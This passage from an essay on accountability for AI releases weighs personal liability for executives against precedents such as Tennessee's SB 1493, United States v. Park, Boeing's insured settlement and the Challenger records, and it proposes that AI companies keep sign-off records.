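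A Tennessee bill for the 2026 session, SB 1493, went further and, as introduced, would have made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide. That would cover people who train a model but may have no say over its release. American food and drug law ties liability more closely to authority. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the power to prevent or correct the problem. Prosecutors did not have to show that he had signed anything or meant any harm. He was fined $250. A similar rule for AI would stop a chief executive from escaping liability by delegating the signature, though it could also punish someone for a failure that no reasonable check would have caught.

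Personal liability may cost people less than it appears to, because companies usually cover their executives' legal expenses and buy insurance for them. When shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX, insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

### Records when nobody is punished

Lawsuits uncovered far less about what had happened to Challenger than the presidential commission did, and the commission could not punish anyone. The McNair settlement sealed the records, NASA agreed not to state its conclusion about Thiokol, and Jane Smith's lawyers never got to question the government's witnesses.

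Thiokol's recommendation against launching came to light partly because it was in writing. On 10 February 1986, Mulloy told a closed hearing that everyone had concluded the cold was not a problem. McDonald interrupted from the back of the room to say that Thiokol had recommended against launching below 53°F and had sent that recommendation to NASA in writing. Without the charts Thiokol had sent, the hearing would have had only the two men's conflicting recollections.

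A record is useful only if investigators can find it. In June 1986, NASA came across a videotape of a readiness review for an earlier mission that included two and a half minutes of discussion about O-ring erosion. Nobody had catalogued it, because no rule required NASA to record those meetings. The commission had already finished its report by then, though it found nothing new on the tape. An AI company could keep much better records by storing the model with the test results available on the day of sign-off and the objections that staff raised, so that an investigator could see what the approver could have known.
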